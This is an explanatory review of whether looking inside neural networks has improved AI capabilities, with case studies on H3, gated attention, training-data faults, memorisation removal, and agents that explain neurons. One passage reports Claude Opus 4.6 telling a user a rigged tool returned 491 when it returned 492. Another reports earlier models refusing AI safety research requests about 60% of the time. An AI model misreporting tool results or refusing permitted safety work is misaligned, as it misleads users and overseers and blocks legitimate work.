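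In the NanoChat result, the gains built on one another, and every step came from timings and scores. One agent found that part of the model was using a slow routine for attention, the operation by which a transformer relates words to each other, and switched it to a faster one. The shared record showed that training now finished with time to spare, so later agents trained on more text, and the score rose.

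Ning and colleagues also ran Parameter Golf under different arrangements for 200 trials each, which shows how much the record mattered:

| Arrangement | Reduction in loss | Trials that improved on the best so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with the shared record | 0.73% | 16 |
| Ten general agents | 0.60% | 10 |
| One general agent | 0.52% | 14 |
| Agents without the record | 0.33% | 3 |

The feedback consisted entirely of text and numbers about earlier trials, including crashes and missed limits, and it more than doubled the gain. Ning and colleagues point out that such traces do not depend on a model's private internals, so they can publish them for others to audit. They also say that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the original transformer. The loops may therefore be good at finding improvements based on existing ideas but much worse at finding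 the kind of idea that a deeper understanding of networks might suggest.

### What failed experiments cost

A loop that learns from scores needs a training run for each lesson, and most runs fail. Of the 1,197 trials, 45 improved on the best result so far, or about one in 27. If the agents had learned only whether each trial was an improvement, each result would have given them about 0.23 bits of information on average, because the answer was nearly always no. Timings and crash reports gave them more, but a tool that could explain why a change had failed might be as informative as many runs.

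*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) illustrates the possible saving with a toy experiment. A search program had to find the right one of 2,187 small logic programs. When it learned only whether each guess was correct, it needed 1,094 checks on average. When every wrong guess also came with an input on which it failed, the search could skip all the other programs that failed on that input, and it needed 10.42 checks on average. Both methods could solve the same tasks, so the extra information reduced the number of checks without extending what the search could find. The count leaves out the computing needed to skip programs, and the experiment involved no neural network.

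Interpretability might supply the equivalent of a failing input by showing, for example, that a model had never learned to carry information across a long document. But Lu's shortcut is safe only because each failing input is a real error. An unreliable feature label could rule out a change that would have worked. Interpretability would also have to help more than methods that take less work. Ji and Ding studied public logs in which agents tried to improve the code behind published machine-learning results. The share of changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth round on, and the average gain fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. They then asked language models to compare pairs of proposed changes before anyone ran them. Early on, the models picked the better change in 82.8% of the cases where they gave a consistent answer. After three or more successful changes, that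 fell to 56.9%, little better than guessing, although the models gave consistent answers more often.

Showing the models a few similar past attempts and their outcomes brought the figure back to 83.5%. Ji and Ding built this step into three automated loops and, over 4,000 training runs, got better final results from the same number of runs. So a few well-chosen notes on past attempts can remove some of the waste that interpretability might remove.

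Whether interpretability has enough left to add depends heavily on how much compute a run takes. If analysing each proposal took as much compute as a training run, the analysis would have to more than double the success rate to be worthwhile. That is a lot to ask when a run takes ten minutes. Developers can do very few full training runs of a frontier model, and analysis could take far less compute than another attempt. The published loops work on small models or on code that is quick to test, where blind search does best, so their success is weaker evidence about the largest models. Developers can search on small models and transfer the results, as Karpathy did, but some problems may appear only at full size.

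Scores can also hide where a fault lies. In the comments on *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, a 2021 forum post about deep learning (DL), one participant recalled spending days on a network with disappointing accuracy. The cause was a bug in a matrix multiplication routine, which gradient descent had partly compensated for. A loop that kept whatever scored better might have gone on tuning the broken network's settings.

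Search loops may also improve interpretability tools. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers gave AlphaEvolve a simple probe and had it generate and evaluate about 2,500 designs. The probes worked on activations, but AlphaEvolve needed only their error rates. The researchers still had to work out why some results were worse on held-out measures than on the ones AlphaEvolve was optimising. If loops like this keep producing better tools, the poor returns so far from looking inside models may not predict later returns. Internal analysis has already improved models in a few cases, such as Goodfire's work on hallucinations.

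### Whether machine-designed successors will be readable

The 2021 post was mainly about a different question: what happens to interpretability if machines take over the design of networks. It started from the history of computer vision, where researchers designed feature detectors by hand until networks learned better ones. People still designed the architecture and the learning algorithm, but the post predicted that machines would take over this work too during the 2020s, and that models would then rearrange their own structure as they learned. It predicted that interpretability would fail because each new system would be "more of a black box, not less".

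Quintin Pope, a commenter, expected the opposite. He argued that current language models tangle different kinds of computation together by pushing them all through one channel, whereas the brain has separate regions for functions such as vision and hearing. A network that optimised its own structure would probably specialise in a similar way. Its parts would have to exchange results in a consistent form, and some part would have to translate that form into human language, so the same translation should work on what the other parts produce. Researchers had already applied a language model's final step, which turns activations into words, to its middle layers and obtained readable words. Others had edited a stored fact by subtracting the model's representation of "Paris" and adding that of "London". The model then gave London as the capital of France, though the method did not always work.

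These are results about ordinary networks, and reading a word from a layer is much easier than understanding the algorithm that put it there. The author answered that 1950s and modern computers both have readable inputs and outputs, yet the modern ones are enormously harder to understand. Pope also thought that architectures would settle into a few successful types, since a specialist in human brains can readily adapt to squirrel brains. The author replied that brains have physical limits on rewiring that software lacks, but later called the post a worst case and agreed that interpretability would be promising if the systems resembled brains. They still disagreed about how fast the systems' complexity would grow, how much harder that would make them to understand, and how much developers would spend on understanding them.

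So far the automated loops have produced mostly ordinary code and no networks that redesign themselves as they run. Google DeepMind counts readability among the advantages of AlphaEvolve's scheduling program, because engineers can debug it and predict what it will do. But Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, called one of AlphaEvolve's chip circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that engineers built it into the next generation of chips. Engineers can accept a surprising circuit because they can specify what it should compute and check that it does, but nobody can write such a specification for a language model.

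A readable change to a training recipe can also leave the resulting network as opaque as before. When the NanoChat agents switched to a faster attention routine, anyone could follow the edit, but the extra training text it made possible altered the weights in ways that nobody examined. Pope suggested training for readability, for instance by making a large model's internal representations easy for smaller models to learn. Companies might accept this because they already use their best models to teach cheaper ones. Pope doubted that readability would follow automatically, since the brain regions that seem most involved in this kind of teaching are among those scientists took longest to understand. The loops that Zhang, Ning and their colleagues built select for tasks solved, accuracy, loss or speed, so a more readable model has no advantage in them unless it also scores better.

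## Whether looking inside models has made them more capable

The four positions differ first on how much a developer gains by looking inside a network. McGrath and the 2023 author expect a lot, but the search loops in the previous section did well without looking inside. Researchers, often at the same companies, have studied networks and designed new ones for long enough that there is a record to check.

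In one online argument about whether interpretability speeds up capabilities, a participant compared its tools to the debuggers that graphics programmers depend on, and thought it absurd to build large networks without an equivalent. Another asked for one substantial advance that such tools had decisively influenced, and thought there were almost none. Someone offered Hyena, a 2023 network design whose paper cited Anthropic's work on induction heads. The citation is weak evidence of influence, because researchers also cite work that merely interested them.

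### Telling whether a gain would have come anyway

For each case, it helps to know what people saw inside the model, what they changed, how much the model improved, and whether ordinary experiments would have led them to the same change. Nobody can answer the last question for certain, but the order of events gives some indication. If a team looked inside the model only after making a change, what they saw may explain the gain but can't have caused it. It also matters whether an easier method, such as searching the training data for odd examples, would have found the same thing.

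Often the gain would have come later anyway, and interpretability only brought it forward. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on training, and a study of its model's internals leads to a change that cuts this by 2%. If trial and error would have found the change six months later, the study saved 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $10 million, before subtracting its own cost. If nobody would have found it for ten years, the study saved $200 million before that cost. Cheap automated search, such as an agent like Karpathy's, shortens the delay for changes it can find, so it lowers the value of finding them by studying internals.

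### Induction heads and the design of H3

A transformer layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic researchers described induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" comes up again later, an induction head finds the earlier "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. They argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt.

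Other researchers were trying to replace attention, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. State space models were one candidate. They process the text once, carrying forward a fixed-size summary, so doubling the text only doubles the computation. But they performed worse than transformers on language.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) introduced a state space design called H3. Its designers first looked for the cause of the gap with two small tests. One, which they named after induction heads, checks whether a model can recall what followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. The other, associative recall, gives the model pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and the right answer is 2. The scores of two-layer models, out of 100, were:

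| Model | Induction head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (older state space design) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space design) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The basic operation in a state space layer is a weighted sum of its inputs so far. This sum can record that *a* and 2 both appeared, but the layer has to multiply one input by another to record that they appeared together. H3 adds this multiplication and a component that can store recent inputs exactly.

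In a simplified example, suppose *a* is (1, 0) and *c* is (0, 1). When the layer reaches the 2, it still holds *a*, so it multiplies the two and stores (2, 0). When it reaches the 4, it adds 4 × (0, 1), and the summary becomes (2, 4). When *a* appears again, the layer multiplies the summary by (1, 0) and gets (2, 0), which contains the answer.

H3 also did better on a real language benchmark, and researchers kept using its tests after they had moved on from the model. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026), for example, uses associative recall to evaluate a state space model that stores each key-value pair as a bump on a curve, at a position that represents the key. In the better-known Mamba designs, a similar lookup ability emerges during training, but the stored pairs are not laid out where a researcher could inspect them.

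Much of this could have happened without interpretability. Both tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, and H3's designers took associative recall from earlier work. Engineers had also built attention to look things up, so an inability to do this was an obvious weakness to look for in a rival design. The study of induction heads added evidence that trained language models rely heavily on this kind of lookup. That was a good reason to choose these two tests out of the many possible ones, and it probably saved some time. The resulting design needed less computation than attention and matched it on the tests.

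### Attention sinks and gates

Within each attention head, the softmax formula converts the relevance of each earlier text fragment into a share of attention, and the shares must add up to 1. Even when no fragment is relevant, the head's attention has to go somewhere. "Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks", the 2023 paper that introduced the StreamingLLM method, found that models put much of this attention on the first few fragments of a text, whatever those are, and called this an attention sink.

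The discovery had an immediate use. Programs that fed a model a very long text could save memory by discarding the oldest tokens, but the model's output became much worse once the sink was gone. StreamingLLM kept the first few tokens along with the most recent ones, and the model continued to work.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, studied a change to the network itself. Most of the team worked on Alibaba's Qwen models. They multiplied the output of each attention head by a gate:

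*Y*′ = *Y* × σ(*XW*)

Here *Y* is the head's output, *X* is the layer's input at the current position, *W* is a small set of extra weights, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a head's output is (4, −2) and its gate is (0.9, 0.05), it passes on (3.6, −0.1). When a head has nothing to add, its gate can close, so the head no longer needs a sink.

The team compared more than 30 versions on models with 1.7 billion and 15 billion weights. The table below shows perplexities for the larger model after it had trained on 400 billion fragments. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next fragments the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

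| Version | Perplexity | Attention on the first fragment |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| Separate gates for each head | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| The same gates for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gates on the information before heads combine it | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| Gates that never close below one half | 5.900 | 45.1% |

The gain did not come from making the model bigger. A version with a single-number gate for each head added only 1.6 million weights and reached a perplexity of 5.792. Adding 400 million weights as extra experts (sub-networks that the model switches between) lowered it only to 5.964. Gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 without gates, and from 7.288 to 7.325 with them.

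The table suggests that the sink was not a defect whose removal made the model better. When all heads had the same gates, the model kept about two-thirds of its sink and still got 85% of the improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues offer another explanation for much of the gain. An attention head applies two matrix multiplications in a row, which are equivalent to a single simpler one, and a gate between them lets the network compute things it otherwise couldn't.

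Removing the attention sink may matter more for very long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the models' original maximum text length, the ungated model scored 79.50 and the gated one 79.77. After Qiu and colleagues extended the maximum to 128,000 tokens, the ungated model scored 31.65 and the gated one 58.82 on tasks at that length. They suggest that ungated models depend on the sink to balance their attention and that the extension upsets this balance, though they have no rigorous theory of this.

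Judging by the order of events, ordinary experiments deserve most of the credit. Gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and Qiu and colleagues became interested in them because of an ablation. In an earlier design, gates chose among several experts, and most of the gain remained when only one expert was left and the gate had nothing to choose between. The team compared the versions first, then examined the activations to find out why some worked better. What they found in the activations led them to test the models on long texts, where they saw the largest difference, but a company that sells long-context models would have run such a test anyway. They have released their sink-free models and code.

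### Faults in the training data

The first of the four routes to a better model was tracing misbehaviour to its cause in the training data, and the best public example comes from Anthropic. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a Russian reply to someone who was awake at 3 a.m. and drinking vodka. The mention of vodka does not seem to have prompted the Russian. The activations already pointed to Russian at the word "next", several words earlier, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed the vodka to champagne.

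The tool behind this finding is a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. It consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it, *z*. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

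|*h* − *R*(*z*)|²

where *R*(*z*) is the rebuilt version. A description that leaves out something important makes for a poor copy, so training favours informative ones. Nothing in the formula requires readable English. The researchers encouraged it by starting both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written. The finished tools captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

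In five conversations, each of which switched to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and hardly mentioned any other. The model seemed to treat the user as a foreigner writing in translation. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated the prompts of some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They later found examples like that.

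The two published accounts differ slightly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a shorter piece for general readers, presents the data as the cause of the behaviour, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the data matched their hypothesis. Neither account reports how many bad examples there were or what happened to the replies after those examples were removed.

A simple program could have searched for training examples with an English prompt and an answer in another language, but it would also have flagged legitimate ones, such as requests for a Russian translation. The researchers learned from the descriptions what kind of mismatch to look for. Someone who started from the symptom and thought about how companies make multilingual training data might have had the same idea, perhaps after a few days.

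In a second case, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, although its written working gave 24 every time. The autoencoder helped to trace this to the training data as well, but the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised mathematics problems with wrong answers attached and used the tool to check that idea.

The system card has two more examples where interpretability added less than it might seem to. In the first, Anthropic monitored features related to being tested during reinforcement learning, and they fired for good reason in about one transcript in 1,000. Some of these transcripts came from faulty exercises, including one with an empty database and one with a false theorem. A developer would want to know about both, because a model can't learn much from an impossible task. But the model usually wrote out its suspicion, so a text search would have found most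 of them. In the second example, refusals to help with AI safety research fell from around 60% in earlier models to 14% in Opus 4.6. Feature analysis showed that Opus 4.6 represented such requests as harmful, but the analysis examined refusals that remained in the new model, so it can't have produced the drop.

One investigation closely resembles the case of the coding assistant that reports passing tests. Researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which suggested a lie. Anthropic then traced how the features influenced each other and found that the model had computed 491 while processing the question and relied more on that result than on the tool's. The deception features became active only after the false report. Retraining the model not to deceive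 might have missed the actual fault, the excess weight it gave its own calculation. Anthropic doesn't report a repair, so the value of the diagnosis is hard to judge.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether searching the training data could replace the autoencoder. They gave AI agents a model with a fault planted through fake documents in its pretraining text. Agents that could search only the pretraining text found the documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help them. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the post-training part, and the autoencoder did help them. It also let some agents succeed without any training data, which matters most to outside inspectors, since a developer always has its own data.

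The tool also often invents details, so the researchers rely on themes that recur over several neighbouring words. Training the tool for a 27-billion-weight model took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. It writes about 500 fragments to describe each activation, which is practical for a few puzzling conversations but far too slow for every step of a training run.

### Weights for memorising and weights for reasoning

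Goodfire has tried to improve a finished model by removing something from it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) separates the weights a model uses to recite its training text from those it uses more generally. The method relies on how fast the loss rises when someone nudges the weights. Near the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so a nudge of size ε in a direction *v* raises the loss by about

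½ × ε² × κ

where κ is the curvature in that direction. Averaged over many examples, κ is high if many of them depend on the direction and low if few do.

In a hypothetical case with 1,000 examples, one direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 on every example, so its average is 1. Another direction stores a single memorised passage and has a curvature of 50 on that passage and 0 on everything else, so its average is 0.05. Removing the directions with the lowest averages should therefore erase the passage and keep the grammar, without anyone having to identify the memorised passages beforehand.

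Sample outputs show the effect. One test prompt was a list of numbers increasing by ten. The original model recited the next entries, "018 028 038 048 058 068", while the edited model gave "019 029 039 049 059 071", which kept the general pattern but not the exact numbers and ended with an arithmetic error. When the prompt was boilerplate from a website's bookmarking button, the original recited the rest of the message, and the edited model made up a similar one. An older method for removing memorised text did worse on these samples. With that method, the model still recited the number list, and on most of the other prompts it just repeated the word "measure".

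According to The Cognitive Revolution, removing the memorisation weights can improve performance on some reasoning tasks. This capability gain comes from analysing the model's weights and requires no further training. But removing those weights also removes facts that most users would miss, so the edited model might suit a developer who plans to connect it to a search engine. A developer who only wants less recitation could also delete repeated passages from the training text before training.

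The result also bears on the self-rewriting argument, which depends on how much of a model is general method and how much is stored knowledge. Goodfire's work suggests that the two can be partly separated. But the general method that remains is still a network, which is far from short, fast code.

### A model built to be readable

The company Guide Labs has tried to build a language model that is interpretable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, Steerling-8B, which has eight billion weights. Just before the step that chooses the next words, a module expresses the model's internal state as a sum of concepts. The model has more than 33,000 labelled concepts and room for information that fits none of them. To supply the labels, the company built a system that annotated over a trillion fragments of training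 text.

The last step in Steerling-8B only adds contributions, so anyone can split the score of a possible next word into exact parts. Suppose the score for "Paris" is 6.0, of which the concept "France" contributes 3.5, "capital cities" 1.5, and the unlabelled remainder 1.0. Suppressing "France" would lower the score to 2.5. Developers can also trace an output to passages in the prompt and to similar training data, so they can diagnose an error and steer the model away from it without retraining.

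Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. The computing power needed to train a model of a given size grows roughly in proportion to the amount of training text, so the other models would have used about 3 to 22 trillion tokens.

The comparison is impressive, but it doesn't show that readability made the model better. Steerling-8B also differs from its rivals in its data and in how it generates text (it fills in hidden words in blocks), and either difference might explain its efficiency. Madsen and colleagues ran a cleaner test, comparing matched models with and without the concept module across about a 1,000-fold range of computing budgets. Models with the module performed slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with scale, and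 measures of readability improved as the models got bigger.

Steerling-8B is evidence that a readable model need not be much weaker than an ordinary one, and companies might be more willing to build one if that holds at larger sizes. The module takes up 4% of the weights in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues expect this to fall below 1% in frontier models, but nobody has built a frontier model this way. Important information could also still go unread in the unlabelled part.

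### How the gains compare

The table includes one earlier case, Goodfire's use of a probe as a source of rewards.

| Case | What people saw inside | What they changed | Measured result | Without looking inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | Heads that look up earlier patterns | A layer that can store and look up pairs | Associative recall of 99.8, against 86.0 for the better older design | Probably, somewhat later |
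| Gated attention | Attention piling up on the first fragment | A gate on each head's output | Perplexity down from 6.026 to 5.761 | Yes, since the comparison of gates came first |
| Replies in the wrong language | Early signs of a foreign language | Nothing reported beyond finding the bad data | None published | Probably, more slowly |
| Repeated wrong answers | Evidence of a fault in the training data | Nothing reported | None published | Yes, since the suspicion came first |
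| Memorisation edit | Directions that few examples use | Removed those directions | Better at some reasoning, worse at recall | Partly, by cleaning the data |
| Steerling-8B | Labelled concepts, by design | Added a concept module | A small fixed cost in performance | There was no gain to explain |
| Goodfire's probe | A signal of hallucination | Rewarded the model using the probe | Hallucinations halved | Perhaps, with outside fact-checking |

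Of these, only gated attention has enough figures to compare its effect with that of more training text. Qiu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model once on 400 billion tokens and once on 3.5 trillion. The extra text cut perplexity from 7.499 to 6.180 and raised the score on a set of mathematics word problems from 27.8 to 69.1. With the smaller amount of text, the gate cut perplexity by 0.095 and raised the mathematics score by about half a point. With the larger amount, it cut perplexity by 0.050 and raised the score by about one point.

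Training on nearly nine times as much text lowered the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, by 0.193. If the loss falls by the same amount each time the text doubles, adding the gate was equivalent to training on about 15% more text in the smaller run and 10% more in the larger. The gate helped the deeper models and the 15-billion-weight model more. If extra text helped those models at the same rate, which is a guess, the gate was equivalent to between about 20% and 65% more text, depending on the model and the length of the run. That is a valuable improvement for less than 2% more running time, but it is far smaller than the gain from the extra text. Most of the credit for the gate's improvement also belongs to trial and error.

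Blind search has produced gains of similar size, such as the 11% speed-up from Karpathy's agent. Looking inside models may help most with cleaning up bad data, since a developer can't fix examples it doesn't know about, but there is no published measure of how much Opus 4.6 gained from this. The public record so far mostly supports the sceptics. Looking inside has helped people choose experiments and understand results, and has occasionally produced an improvement directly, but it has not produced gains comparable to those from computing power and data.

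The public record may understate the gains, because companies have little reason to publish a method that improves their training. Goodfire weighs its business against its public mission when it decides what to release, and a frontier company has more to lose by publishing. Anthropic described the translated examples in research about a safety tool, and similar repairs unrelated to safety might never appear in print. There is also a bias toward overstating the gains, since researchers tend to publish successful diagnoses and leave out the failures. A very large secret gain would be hard to hide for long, because the company's models would need much less computing power than its rivals' to reach the same scores, but a gain of 10 or 20% could easily go unnoticed.

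## How well AI agents do interpretability research

The four positions also differ on how much interpretability research AI systems can do on their own. The 2023 LessWrong author feared a system that could work out how its own network functions, and people who want automated oversight need agents that can inspect new models faster than researchers can. Agents can already run most of the experiments with little help, but researchers have had more trouble getting them to draw correct and useful conclusions.

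### Explaining neurons one at a time

In an early trial in 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the older GPT-2. GPT-4 received passages of text marked with a neuron's activation at each word, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. A language model then used only that explanation and some text to predict the neuron's activation at each word. A program scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

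The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they are unrelated. In an invented example, a neuron's activations on "She moved to Toronto yesterday" are 0, 0, 1, 9 and 0. From the explanation "Canadian cities", the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which scores 0.99. From the explanation "travel", it predicts 0, 6, 0, 4 and 0, which scores 0.36. Nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right, so the procedure can run on every neuron in a model.

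The project used GPT-4 to interpret the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, but succeeded with only 1.7% of them, or about 5,200, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A low score could mean that a neuron responded to several unrelated things, or that GPT-4 had missed a pattern. Many researchers drew the first conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* recounts that the result strengthened the belief that models represent unrelated ideas in the same neuron. This idea, called superposition, was a large part of the case for sparse autoencoders.

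### A loop of hypothesis and test

GPT-4 had written its explanations without running any experiments of its own. A system called InterpAgent does run them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, argue that one-shot explanations rest on little evidence and often fail when someone looks for counterexamples. Their system works mainly on sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma-2 models, and refines each explanation in a loop:

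1. The agent starts with one or more hypotheses about a feature, usually based on the texts that activate it most strongly.
2. For each hypothesis it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not.
3. It runs all of them through the model and records the feature's activations.
4. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures and ranks it against its rivals.
5. It looks at the measures on which the hypothesis did worst, writes revised versions and tests those.

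One of the seven measures is Cohen's *d*, the gap between the average activations on the two sets of prompts divided by the typical spread within a set. If the averages are 6 and 2 and the spread is 2, *d* is 2, a very clear separation. Other measures are based on whether a hypothesis helps to pick out the texts that activate the feature, or on a language model's judgment of how coherent the hypothesis is. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the best hypothesis stops changing.

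In one case, the original label for a feature was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Refinement showed that the feature responded mainly to informal French, which the label had missed. All four revised hypotheses mentioned French and ranked above the original. For another feature, refinement did not converge on one explanation. One hypothesis was about code and equations, another was about medical research, and the original label ranked above all the revised ones. The agent reported that the feature seemed to have several meanings instead of choosing a single label.

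Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used three different models to write the hypotheses, and counted how often each kind of explanation came out on top:

| Model writing the hypotheses | Features tested | Original label ranked best | A revised hypothesis ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

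They conclude that refinement consistently beats the one-shot label. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each original label competed against up to four revisions. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would win 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that, and GPT-4o mini's revisions won less often, which suggests that its first label was usually better than any particular later one. The 80% baseline is rough, since revisions of the same hypothesis tend to resemble each other, but the win rates alone can't show that refinement improves explanations. The agent also writes the test prompts for its own hypotheses, so it may miss prompts that would refute them. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final version, on prompts from another source.

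InterpAgent can also search for features related to a topic, such as Spanish, when nobody knows which ones to study. It runs prompts in Spanish and other languages through the model and tests each feature for higher activations on the Spanish ones. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 16,000 features would yield about 800 false positives by chance, so the system corrects for the number of tests and drops features with small effects. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them. The remaining features responded more strongly to their own category than to random text, for five language families and for code, mathematics and harmful content. These are good results for topics that are easy to recognise in text. An overseer would more often want a feature for something like concealment, where clean examples are hard to collect.

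*NeuronScope* (2026) describes another multi-agent system, which assumes that a neuron may have several meanings. It treats the texts that strongly activate the neuron as a mixture of groups and tries to write a precise explanation for each group. This is a sensible way to handle neurons with several meanings, but in October 2026 one of the people who had made such neurons well known argued that most neurons aren't like this.

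### The claim that neurons are mostly readable

Nick Cammarata launched OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at Goodfire. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames the earlier failure mainly on poor tools and explanations. The essay's best-known figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model. A neuron can push in two directions, and the audit counts each direction, or pole, separately. In passages quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

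Cammarata's favourite example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had cited it for years as evidence that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata looked at the images again for one thing they might share and saw that they were all V-shaped. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He says the network has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by different objects.

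He calls the process that produces such neurons recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on new meanings related to its existing ones as it learns. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it mixed a spelling pattern with an unrelated phrase. Under superposition, things share a neuron because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because the network treats them as similar. Researchers could test the two theories against each other by examining copies of a network saved at different stages of training.

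AI agents could help with interpretability because working out what a neuron's inputs have in common can take a lot of tedious work. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier model that mostly responded to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them. An agent can do that sort of decoding in seconds. The newsletter Hyperdimensional reports that frontier agents could do much of the analysis at a very large scale. Cammarata also expects the work to get easier over time, like a jigsaw, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could mean.

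The same skill is a reason for caution. Hyperdimensional illustrates the theory with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests the connection is that Italy makes them all. A strange list can have a simple rule behind it, but a clever reader can also find a rule for a list that has none, and language models are very good at this. OpenAI's 2023 procedure guarded against this by requiring an explanation to predict activations. The V-shape explanation does fairly well on that test, since it covers the dobermann and the snail as well as the fox. The 90% figure would be more convincing if an independent group tested a random sample of the explanations in the same way.

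The figure is also not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, so the apparent fiftyfold improvement is misleading. As thezvi points out, the two figures describe different models, and having one main job is a looser standard than having an explanation that predicts the neuron's activations well. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error would shift that result by only about four percentage points either way, but the change in standard could shift it by far more.

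IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still seem to him to have more than one meaning. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that partial knowledge of neurons may not reveal what they do together. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. That objection would apply even if the audit's figures were exactly right. Even if only 2 to 4% of poles are not understood, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles in a model with a million neurons. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the main risks of relying on interpretability for safety.

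Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but the technical companion paper meant to document them had not appeared when the debate began. Goodfire would also benefit commercially if networks turned out to be readable. Some OpenAI employees described the essay as historic, while interpretability specialists were mostly much less enthusiastic. Thezvi takes a middle position, arguing that the essay changes how people should think about networks and makes some tasks look easier, but does not show that interpretability is close to solved.

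Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary neurons are as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. An agent tracing a behaviour through a network might therefore work on the neurons directly, without training an autoencoder. This result does not confirm Cammarata's percentages for how many neurons people can read, because a circuit with few parts can still include parts that nobody understands.

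### Two research questions for agents

Explaining a neuron is a small task with a clear target, but a researcher also has to choose what to investigate, recognise when an approach has failed and decide what the results mean. Interpretability tools do not always help agents with larger tasks. In Anthropic's experiment with fake documents, the natural language autoencoder helped only the agents that could not easily find the documents by searching.

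Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the more difficult parts of research with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, additional credit for experiments on specialised chips, and full use of a computer and the web. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could delegate work to copies of themselves.

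Both questions required working with a model's internals. The first was about personality traits. When developers train a model further to make it more cheerful, the change in its weights is a direction in weight space, just as a feature is a direction in activation space. The agent had to find out whether such directions could be used to measure and control a model's personality, whether traits could be combined independently, and whether the traits affected a behaviour that nobody had trained.

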